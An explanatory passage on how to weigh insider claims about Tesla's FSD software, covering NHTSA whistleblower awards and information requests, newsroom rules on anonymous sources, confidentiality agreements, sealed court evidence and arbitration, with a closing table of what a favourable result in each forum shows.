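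NHTSA's first whistleblower award went to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer. He told the agency in 2016 that the company was failing to deal with a design flaw in its engines, according to Claims Journal (2021). In 2020 Hyundai and its sister company Kia agreed to settlements over late recalls of 1.6 million vehicles and inaccurate reports about the defects. A year later, Kim received $24.3 million, which was 30% of the $81 million the government had collected in cash and the maximum share allowed. In March 2026 this was still the only award listed on NHTSA's *Whistleblower Program* page. The award shows that Kim's information was useful in the case, but it doesn't show that everything he told the agency was correct.

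When a tip arrives, an NHTSA lawyer reviews it and passes it to investigators, who may contact the whistleblower. If they open an investigation, they can demand the company's records. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter to Tesla about traffic violations by FSD, shows how much they can ask for. The demands included:

- The miles driven each month with FSD on and off.
- Videos, vehicle logs and crash reports for each incident, with a description of how Tesla searched for them.
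- A timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with what the software perceived and whether this conflicted with the map.
- Tesla's tests and analyses of the problem, including drafts.
- Every related software change and the reason for it.

These records could supply the mileage and the causes that a labeller usually doesn't know. The labeller can help investigators ask for the right records, for example by telling them the internal name of a project on school buses. A company that doesn't respond fully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a limit of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

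The letter cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports from companies and four media reports, but no whistleblower. Someone inside Tesla could still have contacted NHTSA, because the law generally forbids the agency to reveal information that could identify a whistleblower. Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep their answers confidential, so evidence that would settle an insider's claim may reach the agency and never become public.

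### Anonymous sources in the news

The Associated Press allows material from anonymous sources only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, is vital to the story and isn't available on the record. The source must be reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. A manager must approve the material's use, and the story should explain why the source wanted anonymity. Under Reuters' handbook, reporters should normally have two or three sources for information from anonymous sources.

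A former labeller's description of a clip would qualify more easily under the Associated Press rule than his remark that he wouldn't ride in a Tesla robotaxi for any amount of money, because the remark is an opinion. Editors still have to judge whether the sources are independent.

Reporters sometimes write that a source's identity is "known to the publication". This means someone there knows who the source is, so the reporter has probably not invented them. Careful reporters also check that the source worked at the company, perhaps by looking at a payslip or old emails. Readers cannot tell from the phrase alone whether anyone did this, whether the source saw the event, or whether a second person confirmed it. They would learn much more from "a former labeller who reviewed the clip, and whose employment records the reporter checked".

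Newspapers can publish a claim on less evidence than a court would need to act on it. In the United States, a public figure such as Musk can win a defamation case only by showing that the publisher knew a claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A mistaken article can therefore be legal, and the absence of a lawsuit is little evidence that an article is true. A plaintiff trying to prove the claim in court can't use the article in place of a witness, and many states let reporters refuse to identify their sources.

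### Confidentiality agreements and sealed evidence

Many technology workers sign agreements not to disclose their employer's confidential information, often including what they learned about its products. These agreements have legal limits. A 2016 federal law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act, protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also allows them to include trade secrets in a court filing if they file it under seal. US labour law gives most workers who aren't supervisors the right to discuss pay and working conditions. But neither law gives a labeller a general right to give clips to a reporter, and the law against retaliation by carmakers doesn't list talking to the press among the acts it protects.

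As a result, the accounts that reach the public are a skewed sample. Former employees are more likely to speak than current ones, who could lose their jobs, so the public tends to hear about older software. People also feel safer giving a reporter their impressions than giving them documents, and may leave out dates and team names that could identify them. The agreements also silence people with good things to say, because a former engineer who thinks the critics are wrong might need confidential test results to prove it.

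Court cases do not always make evidence public. Tesla's *Motion to Seal the Unredacted Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2023) describes a protective order in the Huang case that restricted the use of confidential material, some of which only the lawyers could see. The Santa Clara County Superior Court (2024) later told the lawyers to work out how to warn Tesla before anyone introduced an exhibit that the company considered confidential. It also allowed Tesla to have a lawyer present to object.

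Other disputes go to arbitration, where an arbitrator decides the case, usually in private. Tesla workers sued over a leak of 75,000 people's personal data, and a federal judge sent their claims to arbitration because of a term in their contracts, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Breach Litigation Over Staff Data Leak Sent to Arbitration* (2025). A similar term could keep a safety dispute out of public view, though these claims weren't about driving software.

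### What a favourable result means

| Forum | Question | Standard of proof | What a favourable result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil trial over a crash | Did a defect or carelessness cause this crash? | More likely than not | The company was at least partly responsible for this crash; the verdict doesn't establish how often such crashes happen |
| Shareholder complaint, before trial | If the alleged facts are true, do they suggest deliberate deception? | Inference of fraud at least as convincing as an innocent explanation | The case can continue, but nobody has proved the facts yet |
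| Retaliation claim | Did a protected complaint contribute to the dismissal? | More likely than not for the worker; clear and convincing evidence for the employer's defence | The company punished the worker for complaining, whether or not the danger was real |
| NHTSA investigation | Is there enough reason to examine a possible defect? | The agency's judgement | The agency takes the problem seriously but has not yet found a defect |
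| NHTSA whistleblower award | Did original information lead to a successful case with penalties above $1 million? | The agency's judgement, within the legal conditions | The information helped the case, though some of the person's claims may be wrong |
| Newsroom | Is the account reliable and important enough to publish? | Editors' judgement and house rules | Editors found the source credible; how much they checked varies |
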